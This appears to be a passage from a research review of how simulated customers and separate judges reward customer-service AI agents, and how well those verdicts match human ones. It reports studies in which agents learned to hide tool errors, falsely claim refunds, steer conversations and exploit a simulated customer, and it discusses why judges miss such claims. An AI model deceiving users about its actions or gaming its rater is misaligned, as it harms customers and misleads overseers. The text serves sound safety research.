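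KnownLieBench also includes a small training experiment whose results at first seem to show the opposite. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B lied in 51% of conversations under the incentive. After training that rewarded the outcome the company preferred, such as store credit instead of a refund, the rate was 50% to 53%, depending on the training method. Rewarding the outcome the customer was owed reduced lying to 40% with one method and produced no clear change with the others.

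However, the researchers also tried rewarding the lies themselves, as identified by a judge, and even this did not clearly increase the rate of lying, which went from 47% to 52% or 55%. If training fails to teach a model to lie when lies are rewarded directly, it is weak evidence about whether lying would emerge as a side effect of some other reward. The runs were short, and only 10% of the original model's conversations earned the reward for the company's preferred outcome. That reward was also the same whether the model persuaded a customer honestly or deceived them. In the booking task, by contrast, the best-rated replies differed from the worst-rated ones by hiding the error.

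### Did the researchers build users that were easy to fool?

The obvious objection to the booking experiment is that its result was built into the prompts. The rater's instructions say that the user doesn't like errors, and the agent's instructions say that the user won't know about an error unless the agent mentions it. In the template for the training conversations, the error message even tells the agent not to suggest buying tickets after an error, which may have made steering easier for the agent to discover. The booking tool also fails every time, so the agent can never earn a good rating by making a booking.

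Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, not to measure how common it would be. They add that a few susceptible users are enough for it to emerge, as the 2% experiment shows, and that Wen and colleagues found similar effects with real people.

The reply is more convincing for some behaviours than for others. The minority experiment used the therapy task, so it doesn't directly support the booking result. But the booking result hardly needs that support, because most real customers also prefer good news and can't see the order system. The remark about disliking errors only makes that preference explicit. The therapy result depends more on the prompts, which instruct the rater to favour approval of a bad habit.

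A more serious weakness of the experiment is that the tool always fails. In a real shop, most refunds go through, so the agent could usually earn good ratings honestly. It might then learn simply to report whatever the tool returned, or it might learn to tell the truth after a success and lie after a failure, just as the therapy agent behaved differently with 2% of its users. The second outcome seems more likely because the error message clearly signals when to lie, but the experiment doesn't show which would happen.

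A fair test would use a tool that usually works but sometimes fails, and would leave out the hints about hidden errors. The rater would get an ordinary task brief and be asked plainly whether the agent had met the goal. Conversations would need to be long enough for the customer to ask what had happened to the refund.

The most important addition would be a control in which the same starting model trains on the same tasks, but with a reward from a state check and a penalty for false reports. If only the agent trained on the user's verdict learned to mislead, the reward would be the likely cause. Code could compare the agent's claims with its tool log, but people would have to read the conversations to find steering, because a remark about gloomy lamps makes no claim that the log could confirm or contradict.

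People should also play the customer in tests of both trained agents. Williams and colleagues avoided experiments with real users partly because encouraging someone's addiction would be unethical. Paid participants pretending to return a kettle would not face that risk, and their judgments would show whether the agent had learned to fool people or only the simulated customer.

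## Giving the verdict to a separate judge with more evidence

A separate judge can score the task instead of the simulated customer, so that the agent gains no reward by winning the customer over. Developers usually also give this judge more evidence, such as the agent's tool calls, and this corrects a different set of errors.

### Two changes that usually come together

Take again the agent that refunds the kettle as store credit but writes that the money is going back to the card. The outcome depends on who gives the verdict and on the evidence they have:

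| | Brief and messages only | Tool calls and database as well |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customer | Probably accepts the false report | Can reject it, but may use the evidence during the chat |
| Separate judge | Probably accepts the false report | Can reject it without affecting the chat |

A separate judge doesn't have to reply to the agent, so the agent can't press it to confirm that all is well. It also isn't playing a role, such as that of a trusting customer. But if it sees only the brief and the messages, it can't tell that the report about the card is false.

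The extra evidence exposes the false report, but a simulated customer who has it during the chat may ask why the refund went to store credit, which no real customer would know to ask. The agent could then learn to rely on such corrections. A developer can avoid this by showing the simulated customer the evidence only after the chat ends, but the model is then effectively a separate judge.

One number is useful for comparing these arrangements:

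discrimination = share of successes accepted − share of failures accepted

With a pass-or-fail reward, a judge's discrimination is the average difference in reward between a successful attempt and a failed one. If it is zero, GRPO has no signal to learn from. A judge that merely becomes stricter accepts fewer failures but also fewer successes, so its discrimination may not improve.

### The same model as participant and as observer

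Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether models judge an argument differently when they are taking part in the conversation. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, and each then received a different answer, with reasoning, that another model had given. In one condition, a user put this forward as an objection to the model's own answer. In the other, the model compared the two answers side by side and chose the more accurate one. The averages were:

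| Role of the model | Accepts a correct counterargument | Accepts a wrong one | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 66% | 45% | 21 points |
| Judge | 56% | 31% | 25 points |

Seven of the eight models accepted the counterargument more often when it came from a user, while GPT-4o mini accepted it less often. As judges, the models accepted fewer wrong arguments but also fewer right ones, so they were only slightly better at telling the two apart.

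A bare assertion such as "The answer should be C" swayed participants most easily. They gave in to it 76% of the time even when their original answer was right. "Your refund is done" is a similar assertion, although a simulated customer has no earlier answer to abandon.

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) compared the two roles using the reactions of real people. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other hadn't. Eight models judged every reply twice, once playing the poster and once as an observer predicting the poster's reaction.

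As observers, all eight models made fewer false accepts and more false rejects. The change was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When it played the poster, it accepted 84% of the replies that had worked and 75% of those that hadn't, compared with 24% and 17% as an observer. Although it made far fewer false accepts as an observer, its discrimination fell from 9 points to 6.

A model's role can also change what it blames for a failure. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 200 records of failures that had no clear cause. Each model judged whether the agent or outside circumstances were at fault, first in the role of that agent and then as an outside auditor. The answer changed in 6% to 39% of cases, depending on the model and the type of record. In most of those cases, the model blamed circumstances when it was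 in the agent's role and blamed the agent when it was the auditor. Random variation would have produced about as many changes in each direction. The records have no right answer, so the experiment can't show which role leads to better judgments.

Having an observer give the verdict instead of the simulated user therefore seems to make it stricter but not much more accurate. This fits Naous and colleagues' finding that assistants trained on a simulated user's ratings performed about as well as those trained on an outside judge's. Stricter verdicts may still be worth having if false accepts are the main worry, but a large improvement probably requires giving the judge more evidence.

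### What to show the judge

For the kettle and the lamp, a developer could give the judge any of the following:

| Evidence | What it could reveal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool log | The agent never issued the refund, or the system refused it | The judge can easily overlook a missing call |
| Expected result | The replacement lamp is white instead of black | The judge may fail a valid alternative |
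| Policy text | The return period had already ended | The wording may be ambiguous |
| Rubric, a list of points to check | The agent skipped the identity check | It covers only what its author thought of |
| Access to the order system | The system accepted the refund but later cancelled it | The judge has to decide what to look up |

The tool log is close to the minimum a judge needs to catch an agent falsely reporting a refund. Its most valuable part is the order system's responses, because the agent doesn't write them. The expected result makes omissions easier to notice, but someone has to work it out for each task, as they would for a state check. A developer who has both the expected result and a real database can have a program compare them and use the judge for what the database doesn't record.

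### Judging from an inferred database

Building a realistic order system takes a lot of engineering. Chuang and colleagues, who work at PayPal, replaced it with language models in a method they call Proxy State-Based Evaluation. In the kettle example, it would work like this:

1. A developer writes a scenario object. It contains the customer's goal and facts, the starting contents of the order system, the expected final state and the expected behaviour of the agent. The simulated customer gets only the goal and its own facts.
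2. The customer and the agent talk until the customer signals that its goal has been met, or until they reach ten turns.
3. When the agent calls a tool, a language model plays the order system. It writes a result based on the scenario's facts and the current state.
4. After each call, another model, the state tracker, works out the state of the imaginary database. A lookup changes nothing. A refund changes the state only if the tool's result reports success.
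5. A judge compares the final state and the messages with the scenario. It decides whether the agent met the goal and, if not, whether the agent or the simulated customer was at fault.

(A further judge looks for facts that the simulated customer or the tools have made up.)

The customer's signal ends the conversation but gives the agent no reward. If the agent writes "refunded" without a successful refund call, the inferred state should still show no refund and the judge should fail the episode. The agent's claims can still affect the tracker, because it reads the conversation as well as the tool results. Three people checked 50 of the tracker's updates and found 92% correct.

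Chuang and colleagues report that people and the judges agreed more than 90% of the time, which appears to be an average over three questions. Two experts labelled 50 conversations, and their agreement with the judges was 94.7% on whether the tools had invented facts, 94.7% on whether the customer had, and 82.7% on whether the agent had met the goal, which is the verdict that would serve as a reward.

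Even the 82.7% figure may overstate agreement. The paper describes it as the share of conversations on which both experts and the judge agreed, but no whole number of conversations out of 50 gives 82.7%. It matches 124 agreements in 150 pairwise comparisons. With yes-or-no labels, that would mean all three agreed on only 37 conversations, or 74%. Some of the disagreement may be between the two experts, so the judge's errors don't necessarily account for all of it.

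The choice of judge also affects the scores. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge instead, the success rates of all five agents fell by 5 to 12 points, but their ranking stayed the same.

The verdicts were still good enough to select training data. Chuang and colleagues took a stronger model's conversations, kept those the judge passed, and trained a Qwen3 agent to imitate them. The agent's success rate rose from 65.6% to 77.3%, and it also rose under the Gemini judge. Training on the agent's own passed conversations raised the rate only to 67.1%.

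### What a judge misses when it reads only the reply

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured the value of the tool log by planting errors in correct runs. A scripted agent handled 100 requests at a simulated support desk without a mistake. A program then made 300 altered copies of these runs, each with a single error. Four of the six kinds of error left the agent's final reply unchanged, such as issuing a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible.

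Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small and now old model, judged all 400 runs from the request and the final reply alone. On the four kinds of error that didn't change the reply, it rejected between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it rejected the matching correct runs just as often. Its discrimination was necessarily zero because it read the same text in both cases.

When the same model received every step and an instruction to check each one, it caught all 200 of these errors and rejected none of the 100 correct runs. But the instruction had changed along with the evidence, which is also a problem with GAUGE's comparison of raters with and without tool calls. Mohammadi therefore tested every combination. On errors that left the reply unchanged, discrimination was:

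| Evidence | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | 0 | About 0 |
| Every step | 69 points | 100 points |

The judge needed the steps to detect these errors at all, and it used them better when told to check them.

The judge did much worse on invented promises. In 50 runs, the program had added a false sentence to an otherwise correct reply. Even when it could see every step and had been told to check them, the judge caught only nine, eight of which contained the same sentence about a voucher. One reply ended, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order." Nothing in the log mentioned a subscription, but the judge checked the steps, found no fault and passed the run with 92% confidence. Of the planted errors, this kind is the most like a false refund report, and the tool log alone did little to help the judge catch it.

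Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5 14B act as the agent in 60 episodes. A rule-based checker marked 13 of them as failures, all because the agent had stopped too early. The judge given every step caught only six of these. In the seven it missed, the agent had only looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded as if the issue had been resolved. The judge given only the reply caught 11 of the 13, though it also rejected 18 of the 47 episodes that the checker had passed.

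Thirteen episodes are too few to rank the two judges, and a stronger model would probably do better. The misses may have happened because a judge that checks each step looks at what the agent did, and when an agent promises a refund but never issues it, there is no bad step to find. Including the expected result would help, because the judge could then notice that the refund is missing. A separate instruction to compare each claim in the reply with the log would also help, though Mohammadi didn't test one.

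### Judges that can look things up

A judge with access to the environment can gather evidence that the log doesn't contain. *AJ-Bench*, by Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), tests such judges on 516 records of agents searching the web, working with files and databases, and editing office documents. For the file, database and document tasks, the researchers replay the agent's actions to restore the final state, which the judge can then inspect with tools.

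The benchmark reports an F1 score (maximum 100), which combines the share of accepted runs that really succeeded with the share of successful runs that the judge accepted.

| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (low reasoning effort) | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best judge without tools, scoring 75.1, more than ten points above DeepSeek-V3.2. Access to the environment let DeepSeek-V3.2 surpass that score. Allowing more rounds of tool use raised scores further, especially when the limit had been low. More reasoning raised scores less reliably. GPT-5 mini did better at medium effort than at low effort, but its score fell at high effort.

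None of the tasks involve customer service. The nearest are the database tasks, where tools helped much less. GPT-5 mini went from 65.5 to 67.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 66.3 to 72.7. Shi and colleagues built this part of the benchmark so that roughly half the runs are successes, which means a judge that accepts everything would score about 66.7. On presentation slides, the two judges gained 31 and 25 points. Perhaps a judge can see at a glance whether the agent has edited a slide, but has to query a database in the right place to find a change. Giving a judge query access to a shop's order system is clearly no substitute for telling it what to look for.

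### The agent still writes much of the evidence

A separate judge usually reads the agent's messages, and it has to if the reward is to cover honesty and clarity. This gives the agent a way to influence the verdict. Kim and Khashabi's judges accepted 31% of the wrong counterarguments even though nobody pressed them to agree. During training, an agent could also learn which phrases a particular judge accepts, just as it might with a simulated customer.

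A developer can limit this by splitting the judgment into two calls. The first judge would get the tool results and the database, but no messages, and list what had changed. The second would compare the agent's claims with that list. The agent's prose could then affect the verdict on its honesty, but not on whether the refund exists.

### Getting too much help from the simulated customer

Even if the verdict is perfect, an agent that practises with a simulated customer may learn habits that work only with that customer. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, found signs of this in service agents they trained at Baidu. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, but the reward came entirely from the database. The agent earned reward when a tool call brought the records closer to the required state, and lost it when a call moved them further away or broke a rule.

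The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model under two conditions that differed only in the customer's temperature. At 0.1 the customer's replies were highly predictable, and at 1.0 they were more varied. The agent trained with the more predictable customer learned faster and reached higher training rewards.

Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents on τ²-bench with GPT-4.1 as the customer. The retail score of the agent trained at 0.1 peaked around step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. The agent trained at 1.0 held steady or kept improving, and eventually overtook it. When the test customer was DeepSeek-V3.2, the same model used in training, the agent trained at 0.1 showed no decline, so a developer who tested only with that model would have missed the problem.

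Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking. They say the agent learns phrasings that reliably draw extra hints or favourable answers from one particular model. In the kettle and lamp example, it might find a question that makes the simulated customer recite its whole brief, including the original card and the black lamp. The agent could then update the records correctly without learning how to get the same details from a curt human customer.

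The scores don't prove that this happened. The agent may instead have become used to one way of talking because its training had too little variety. Either explanation would account for its worse performance with GPT-4.1, and in both cases the database reward didn't reveal the problem. The result also matters for *LOGIGEN*'s main claim, a 79.5% success rate on τ²-bench, because DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and that test. That agent trained at a temperature of 1.0, which held up better in the comparison, but its score with an unfamiliar customer could still be lower.

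### What a separate judge costs

Mohammadi's step-checking judge took 10.4 seconds per run on one workstation. At that speed, a single judge would take about three hours to score the 1,024 conversations in one UserRL training step. Developers can run many judges in parallel, but they have to pay for the hardware. Taking a majority vote of three verdicts tripled the time with no measurable gain, largely because the three usually missed the same errors. A judge that queries the environment also needs a restored copy of it for each run. Chuang and colleagues' method calls the state tracker after every tool call.

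A judge with more evidence may also reject outcomes that a customer would be happy with. In 175 of Mohammadi's 300 faulty runs, the refund or the referral to a human was still correct, and the step-checking judge rejected 77% of them. The shop would often want this, because an agent that skips the eligibility check may pay out correctly one time and wrongly the next. But when Qwen2.5 14B acted as the agent, the judge also rejected four episodes that the rule-based checker had passed, in which the agent had merely repeated a call. An agent trained on such verdicts might learn not to double-check an order.

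As in a state check, the expected result can also cause false rejects when a customer decides to keep the kettle after all. The developer could instruct the judge to accept any change the customer agreed to, but that would reward an agent for talking the customer out of the return when the refund tool has failed. To distinguish the two cases, the judge needs the conversation as well as the records, because the reason the customer changed their mind is in the conversation.

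## Shared errors when agent, user and judge come from one model family

A separate judge adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the simulated customer. Shared mistakes are most likely when both belong to one model family, meaning models from one developer that share data, training methods or ancestry. The agent often belongs to the same family too. In the booking experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct played both the agent and the customer who rated it.

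### Three effects on the kettle and the lamp

Self-preference means that a model gives higher scores to writing like its own. Suppose a Qwen agent and a Llama agent both return the kettle and exchange the lamp correctly. A Qwen judge shows self-preference if it gives the Qwen agent 6 out of 7 and the Llama agent 5 only because it prefers the Qwen agent's phrasing.

Correlated error means two models tend to miss the same mistakes. Suppose the agent returns the kettle, forgets the lamp and ends with a detailed summary of the refund. The simulated customer and the judge both have the brief, which mentions the lamp, so either could notice the omission, but if their training is similar, both may overlook it.

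Models can also share assumptions about what the customer meant. Suppose the shop sells the lamp in matte black and gloss black, and the brief says only "black". The agent orders matte without asking, the simulated customer is content and the judge passes the episode. A real customer who wanted gloss would be annoyed, but nothing in the brief or the tool log shows a mistake.

Self-preference probably matters less in GRPO than in comparisons between different agents. If a judge adds 0.75 points to every attempt by one agent, the group average also rises by 0.75 and the advantages stay the same. The preference affects training only when some attempts resemble the judge's own writing more than others do. The agent would then gradually take on the judge's style. Correlated errors and shared assumptions are more serious because they can lead the judge to reward attempts that fail the customer.

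### Two checks that accept the same failures

Suppose the simulated customer and a separate judge each wrongly accept 20% of failed attempts, and the developer rewards an attempt only if both accept it. If their mistakes are independent, the developer rewards 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of failed attempts.

The phi coefficient, φ, measures how far the mistakes go together. If p is the false-accept rate of each check, then:

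φ = (share both accept − p²) / (p(1 − p))

It is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if the two checks accept exactly the same failures. Rearranging gives:

share both accept = p² + φp(1 − p) = 0.04 + 0.16φ

| φ | Failures that both accept | Customer's false accepts that the judge catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 48% |
| 0.7 | 15.2% | 24% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

If the simulated user's and judge's verdicts on failed tasks correlate at φ = 0.7, adding the judge lowers the false-accept rate only from 20% to 15.2%. The developer should calculate φ from failed tasks alone. Including successful tasks would make the verdicts correlate simply because both checks tend to accept successes.

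### How training finds the failures that both miss

These percentages describe the agent's failures before training, and training changes which failures occur. Suppose a task is so hard that all eight attempts in a GRPO group fail. If the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that at least one passes both checks is 28% when the checks are independent and 73% when φ = 0.7. If exactly one passes, it receives the +2.65 advantage of a lone success.

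Perhaps the attempt that passed both checks forgot the lamp and wrote a tidy summary. As training reinforces this behaviour, it makes up a growing share of the agent's failures. Once it accounts for 90% of them, the two checks accept at least 90% of failures, although neither check has changed. A false-accept rate measured before training can therefore be far too low by the end of training. Independent checks slow this process because they accept fewer failures for training to reinforce, but they don't prevent it.

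The risk that the agent learns to rely on false accepts is smaller on tasks where it often succeeds, because a real success earns the same reward. The risk may be larger if the agent, simulated user and judge come from one model family. If the agent forgets an item, such as a lamp, whatever caused the mistake could also make the simulated user and judge overlook it.

### Models from different developers also share errors

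The best evidence on correlated errors comes from exam questions, which have known answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. On the leaderboard with 71 models, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the one with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

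Sharing a developer explained only a little of the agreement between models' errors. After controlling for the models' accuracy, a shared developer was associated with 2.2 percentage points more agreement on the smaller leaderboard and 6.6 on the larger. On the smaller leaderboard, a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement. Two strong models from different companies may therefore share more errors than two weak ones from the same company.

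Models from different developers may also be related. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at what such similarity does to judges. They measured the similarity of two models as follows:

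similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Nine judges marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after controlling for the models' real accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

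The higher marks for models similar to the judge look like self-preference but could come entirely from correlated error. A judge with no answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would have given that answer itself. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that models from different developers made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. They note that their results are correlations. To prove that similarity causes the higher marks, they would need to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

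Results from exam questions may not hold for service conversations. The models in both studies are also old now, but if the trend has continued, today's stronger models share more of their errors than those models did.

### Do judges favour their own family?

Research on self-preference began with models judging their own output. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models recognise and favour text they have written. Some leaderboards therefore leave the judge model out of the ranking, but Goel and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because the judge may still favour similar models.

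It is difficult to separate favouritism from quality. If a Qwen judge prefers Qwen's answers, they may simply be better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, dealt with this by comparing what different judges thought of the same answers. Four judges, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, each compared answers from all four families to 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments. No judge rated its own answers, only those of a relative. A family's lift is then:

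lift = average score from its own family's judge − average score from the other three judges

A win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5. Qwen's answers averaged 0.620 from the Qwen judge and 0.544 from the other judges, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. All four families scored higher with their own judge than with the others, by between 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. The Qwen judge scored Qwen's answers 16 points higher than other families' answers, but about half of that gap came from the quality of Qwen's answers rather than bias.

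Familiar wording may explain much of the same-family effect. Awuni and colleagues calculated the probability each judge assigned to the text of each answer, and judges tended to prefer the answer with the more probable text. Controlling for this probability shrank the same-family effect by 61%. This suggests that in GRPO, a judge could favour the more predictably worded of two attempts by the same agent, even if both did the same thing.

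Judges' bias toward their own model family varies by family and by test. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to their own families after controlling for quality, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

### Changing the customer and the judge in GAUGE

The closest evidence on service agents comes from the GAUGE audit. Bodhwani and colleagues measured same-family preference by comparing two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5:

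extra = (Claude judge − GPT judge, for Claude agents) − (Claude judge − GPT judge, for other agents)

The result was 0.75 points on the 7-point scale. GPT-5.5 scores lower in general, but the subtraction removes that difference. An extra 0.75 points could easily lift an agent's score above a pass mark. However, some of the other agents are from OpenAI, so the figure may combine a Claude judge's bias toward Claude with a GPT judge's bias toward GPT.

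Even with the extra points for Claude agents, the Claude judge ranked three OpenAI configurations highest. The state-based results put the two configurations of Claude Opus 4.6 first and second. The Claude judge placed those two fourth and sixth, and the GPT-5.5 judge, which comes from a different model family, was further off, placing them ninth and eighth.

Bodhwani and colleagues also replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.4 as the simulated customer and reran all 25 agent configurations. The rank correlation between the Claude judge's scores and the state-based results barely changed, from 0.94 to 0.93. The judge's ability to rank agents therefore didn't depend on the customer also being a Claude model.

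Success rates were less stable. In a smaller test with 12 configurations of a Claude agent, the average success rate was 32% with the Claude customer and 21% with the GPT customer. GPT-5.4 may simply be a more difficult customer, or Claude agents may do better with a Claude customer. The test can't distinguish these explanations because every agent in it was Claude. The customers in GAUGE only held the conversations, so the swap doesn't show whether a simulated customer would favour agents from its own family when judging success.

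### What a panel of judges can and can't fix

Averaging several judges cancels out mistakes that differ from judge to judge and leaves those they share. Bodhwani and colleagues tested this on the 87 pairs of agents with similar success rates. The 31% error rate of Claude Opus 4.8, which they treat as the best single judge, came from 27 mistakes. The average of four judges, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, also got 27 wrong. (GPT-5.4 alone got 26 wrong.)

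They conclude that the judges make the same errors on the same pairs, but their own breakdown suggests that the overlap is only partial. Between them, five scoring methods got 60 pairs wrong. All five were wrong on only four of these pairs, and just one method was wrong on each of 22 others. The five methods include a satisfaction rating and a pooled score, so they aren't the same as the four judges. Still, the breakdown shows that methods with the same error rate don't necessarily get the same pairs wrong.

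Some of the 31% may come from error in the agents' measured success rates, which no panel of judges could correct. These rates have a standard error of 3 to 4 points for most of the stronger agents, so in some close pairs the agent with the lower measured rate may actually be better.

Correlation limits panels even when their members come from many families. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average φ between two judges' errors was 0.391. For k judges, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

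effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9, this gives 2.18. More judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best member.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. People disagreed strongly on a third of the items, so some of these "errors" are debatable, but Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that classical methods of combining votes assume independent errors, while language models share training data and methods.

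A second judge may improve a service agent's reward enough to be worthwhile if it catches failures that the first one misses, but a fifth probably won't. The developer would do better to spend the money on giving one good judge evidence that the others lack, such as the expected result.

### Judges and customers from other families

Using a judge from a different family than the agent is a sensible, inexpensive precaution against self-preference. But the GAUGE rankings show that such a judge can still be less accurate, and the leaderboard results suggest that it will share many errors with the simulated customer. φ is therefore not necessarily low just because the two models have different makers.

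Suh and colleagues trained assistants with rewards from a Qwen judge and a Mistral judge, then scored them on WildBench with three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Using different judges for the final test can reveal whether an assistant learned to exploit the training judges, unless it exploits a weakness that all five models share.

The Baidu agent apparently came to depend on the habits of the predictable DeepSeek customer it was trained with. Training with several simulated customers can prevent this, and they can all come from one model family. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, every simulated user was a Qwen model, but the assistant trained with a role-playing user scored 88.5 with that user and 72.9 with a more realistic one, trained on real people's messages. The assistant trained with the more realistic user scored 88.7 with the role-playing user and 82.5 with the one it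 was trained with.

Simulated customers from different model families can also be wrong in the same direction. In Phan and colleagues' tests, commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all made τ-bench tasks too easy, inflating success by about 20 points. A developer who saw only the simulated results might take this agreement as a sign of accuracy. Mixing the three developers' models would have been about as misleading as using any one of them.

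### Training runs that change the simulated user

No published training run appears to have varied only the family of the simulated user. Four experiments come close:

| Experiment | Users in training | Why it doesn't isolate family |
|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Qwen3-32B or GPT-4o | GPT-4o is stronger and also played the user in the test |
| Phan and colleagues | GPT-5.5 or a trained Qwen3.5 model | Only the Qwen model had training in imitating people |
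| Suh and colleagues | Several Qwen models | The family stayed the same |
| Bao and colleagues | Two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss | The family stayed the same |

Qian and colleagues found that their Qwen agents generally did better after training with GPT-4o as the simulated user than with Qwen3-32B. The improvement could come from the change of model family, from GPT-4o being a stronger user, or from the agents having practised with the user from the test. In Phan and colleagues' experiment, agents trained with the Qwen-based simulator did better with all nine unfamiliar users than agents trained with GPT-5.5, averaging 29.54 compared with 26.10. The simulator's training on human conversations is a likelier reason for this than its model family.

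*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily such a comparison can mislead. After four passes through the training data, the two agents each did better with the size of simulated user they had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points, but after eight passes the order had reversed. Elsewhere in the paper, three runs of the same configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points, so one run per condition is too few to detect a modest family effect.

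A direct test would train Qwen and Llama agents separately with a Qwen customer and a Llama customer, using the customer's verdict as the reward and repeating each of the four combinations several times. Comparing the verdicts with a state check would then give the number of false accepts. A customer that is simply more lenient would be lenient with both agents, so a higher rate of false accepts in the two same-family pairs than in the two mixed pairs would point to the shared model family as the cause.

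### Abstaining on close calls

A judge can also abstain when two agents' scores differ by no more than sampling noise. When Bodhwani and colleagues allowed this, the judge's error rate on the close pairs it ranked fell from 31% to 14.8%, but it ranked only 31% to 49% of the close pairs, depending on how cautious the abstention rule was. The 14.8% is a rough figure because it matches four errors in 27 pairs.

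In training, the developer could leave out attempts on which the customer and the judge disagree. This would remove some noise from the reward but not shared errors, because when both models overlook the lamp, they agree, often with confidence. Leaving out disagreements could even make training worse if it discarded honest attempts that only one model rejected while keeping every failure that both accepted.

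### Writing down what the customer meant

Neither abstaining nor a panel helps if every model assumes that "black" means matte. Someone has to decide what the customer wants before the conversation starts. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) does this for 516 tasks in simulated apps. It takes a complete request, such as returning a particular Nike shirt, and makes it ambiguous by removing the brand and adding other recent shirt purchases. The missing detail goes into a hidden list of questions and answers. The simulated user reveals an answer only if the agent asks for it, and otherwise tells the agent to decide for itself. A program then checks the final state and whether the agent asked for everything it needed.

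GPT-5.5 completed 41.8% of these tasks, and 78.1% when given the missing information at the start. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding out what the user wanted, and a judge with the same assumptions as the agent might have missed this. The method works with any model family as the user because the intended result is fixed in advance. But it covers only the ambiguities its designers included. If they hadn't thought about the lamp's finish, for example, the program would also accept matte.

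## How far simulated verdicts agree with those of people

A simulated customer's verdict should at least match people's verdicts on similar conversations if it is to replace a person's. Researchers have tested this several times, with results ranging from hardly any agreement to almost perfect agreement. Much of the difference comes from how they measured agreement, what they asked the raters, and what the raters could see.

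### Four measures of agreement

Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 episodes and succeeds in 900 of them. One simulated customer accepts every episode. Another accepts 860 of the successes and 40 of the 100 failures.

| Measure | Accepts everything | Accepts 860 successes and 40 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.56 |
| False-accept rate | 100% | 40% |

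The percentages make the two customers look almost equally good, although the first has no ability to tell success from failure. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two raters would agree if each accepted its usual share of episodes but picked which ones at random. For the customer who accepts everything, expected agreement is 90%, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

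Kappa weights false accepts and false rejects equally. For training, the false-accept rate also matters separately, because every false accept rewards a failed attempt.

For ratings, researchers usually report Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 if two raters put the conversations in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Because ρ depends only on order, a simulated customer who always gives one point more than a person still has a ρ of 1, even though more failed conversations may reach the pass mark. This makes ρ a suitable measure when GRPO uses the rating itself as the reward, since a constant bonus cancels out within a group, but not when the developer turns ratings into passes and fails.

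### GPT-5.1 and 451 human customers

Zhou and colleagues made the most complete comparison on service tasks. They had 451 people play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, talking to an agent built on GPT-5.2. They then had 31 language models, four of them trained specifically to imitate people, play the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

After each conversation, the participant reported in a survey whether the agent had completed the task, how efficient and human-like it was, how smoothly the conversation went and whether they would use the agent again. Language models answered the same questions about the same conversations.

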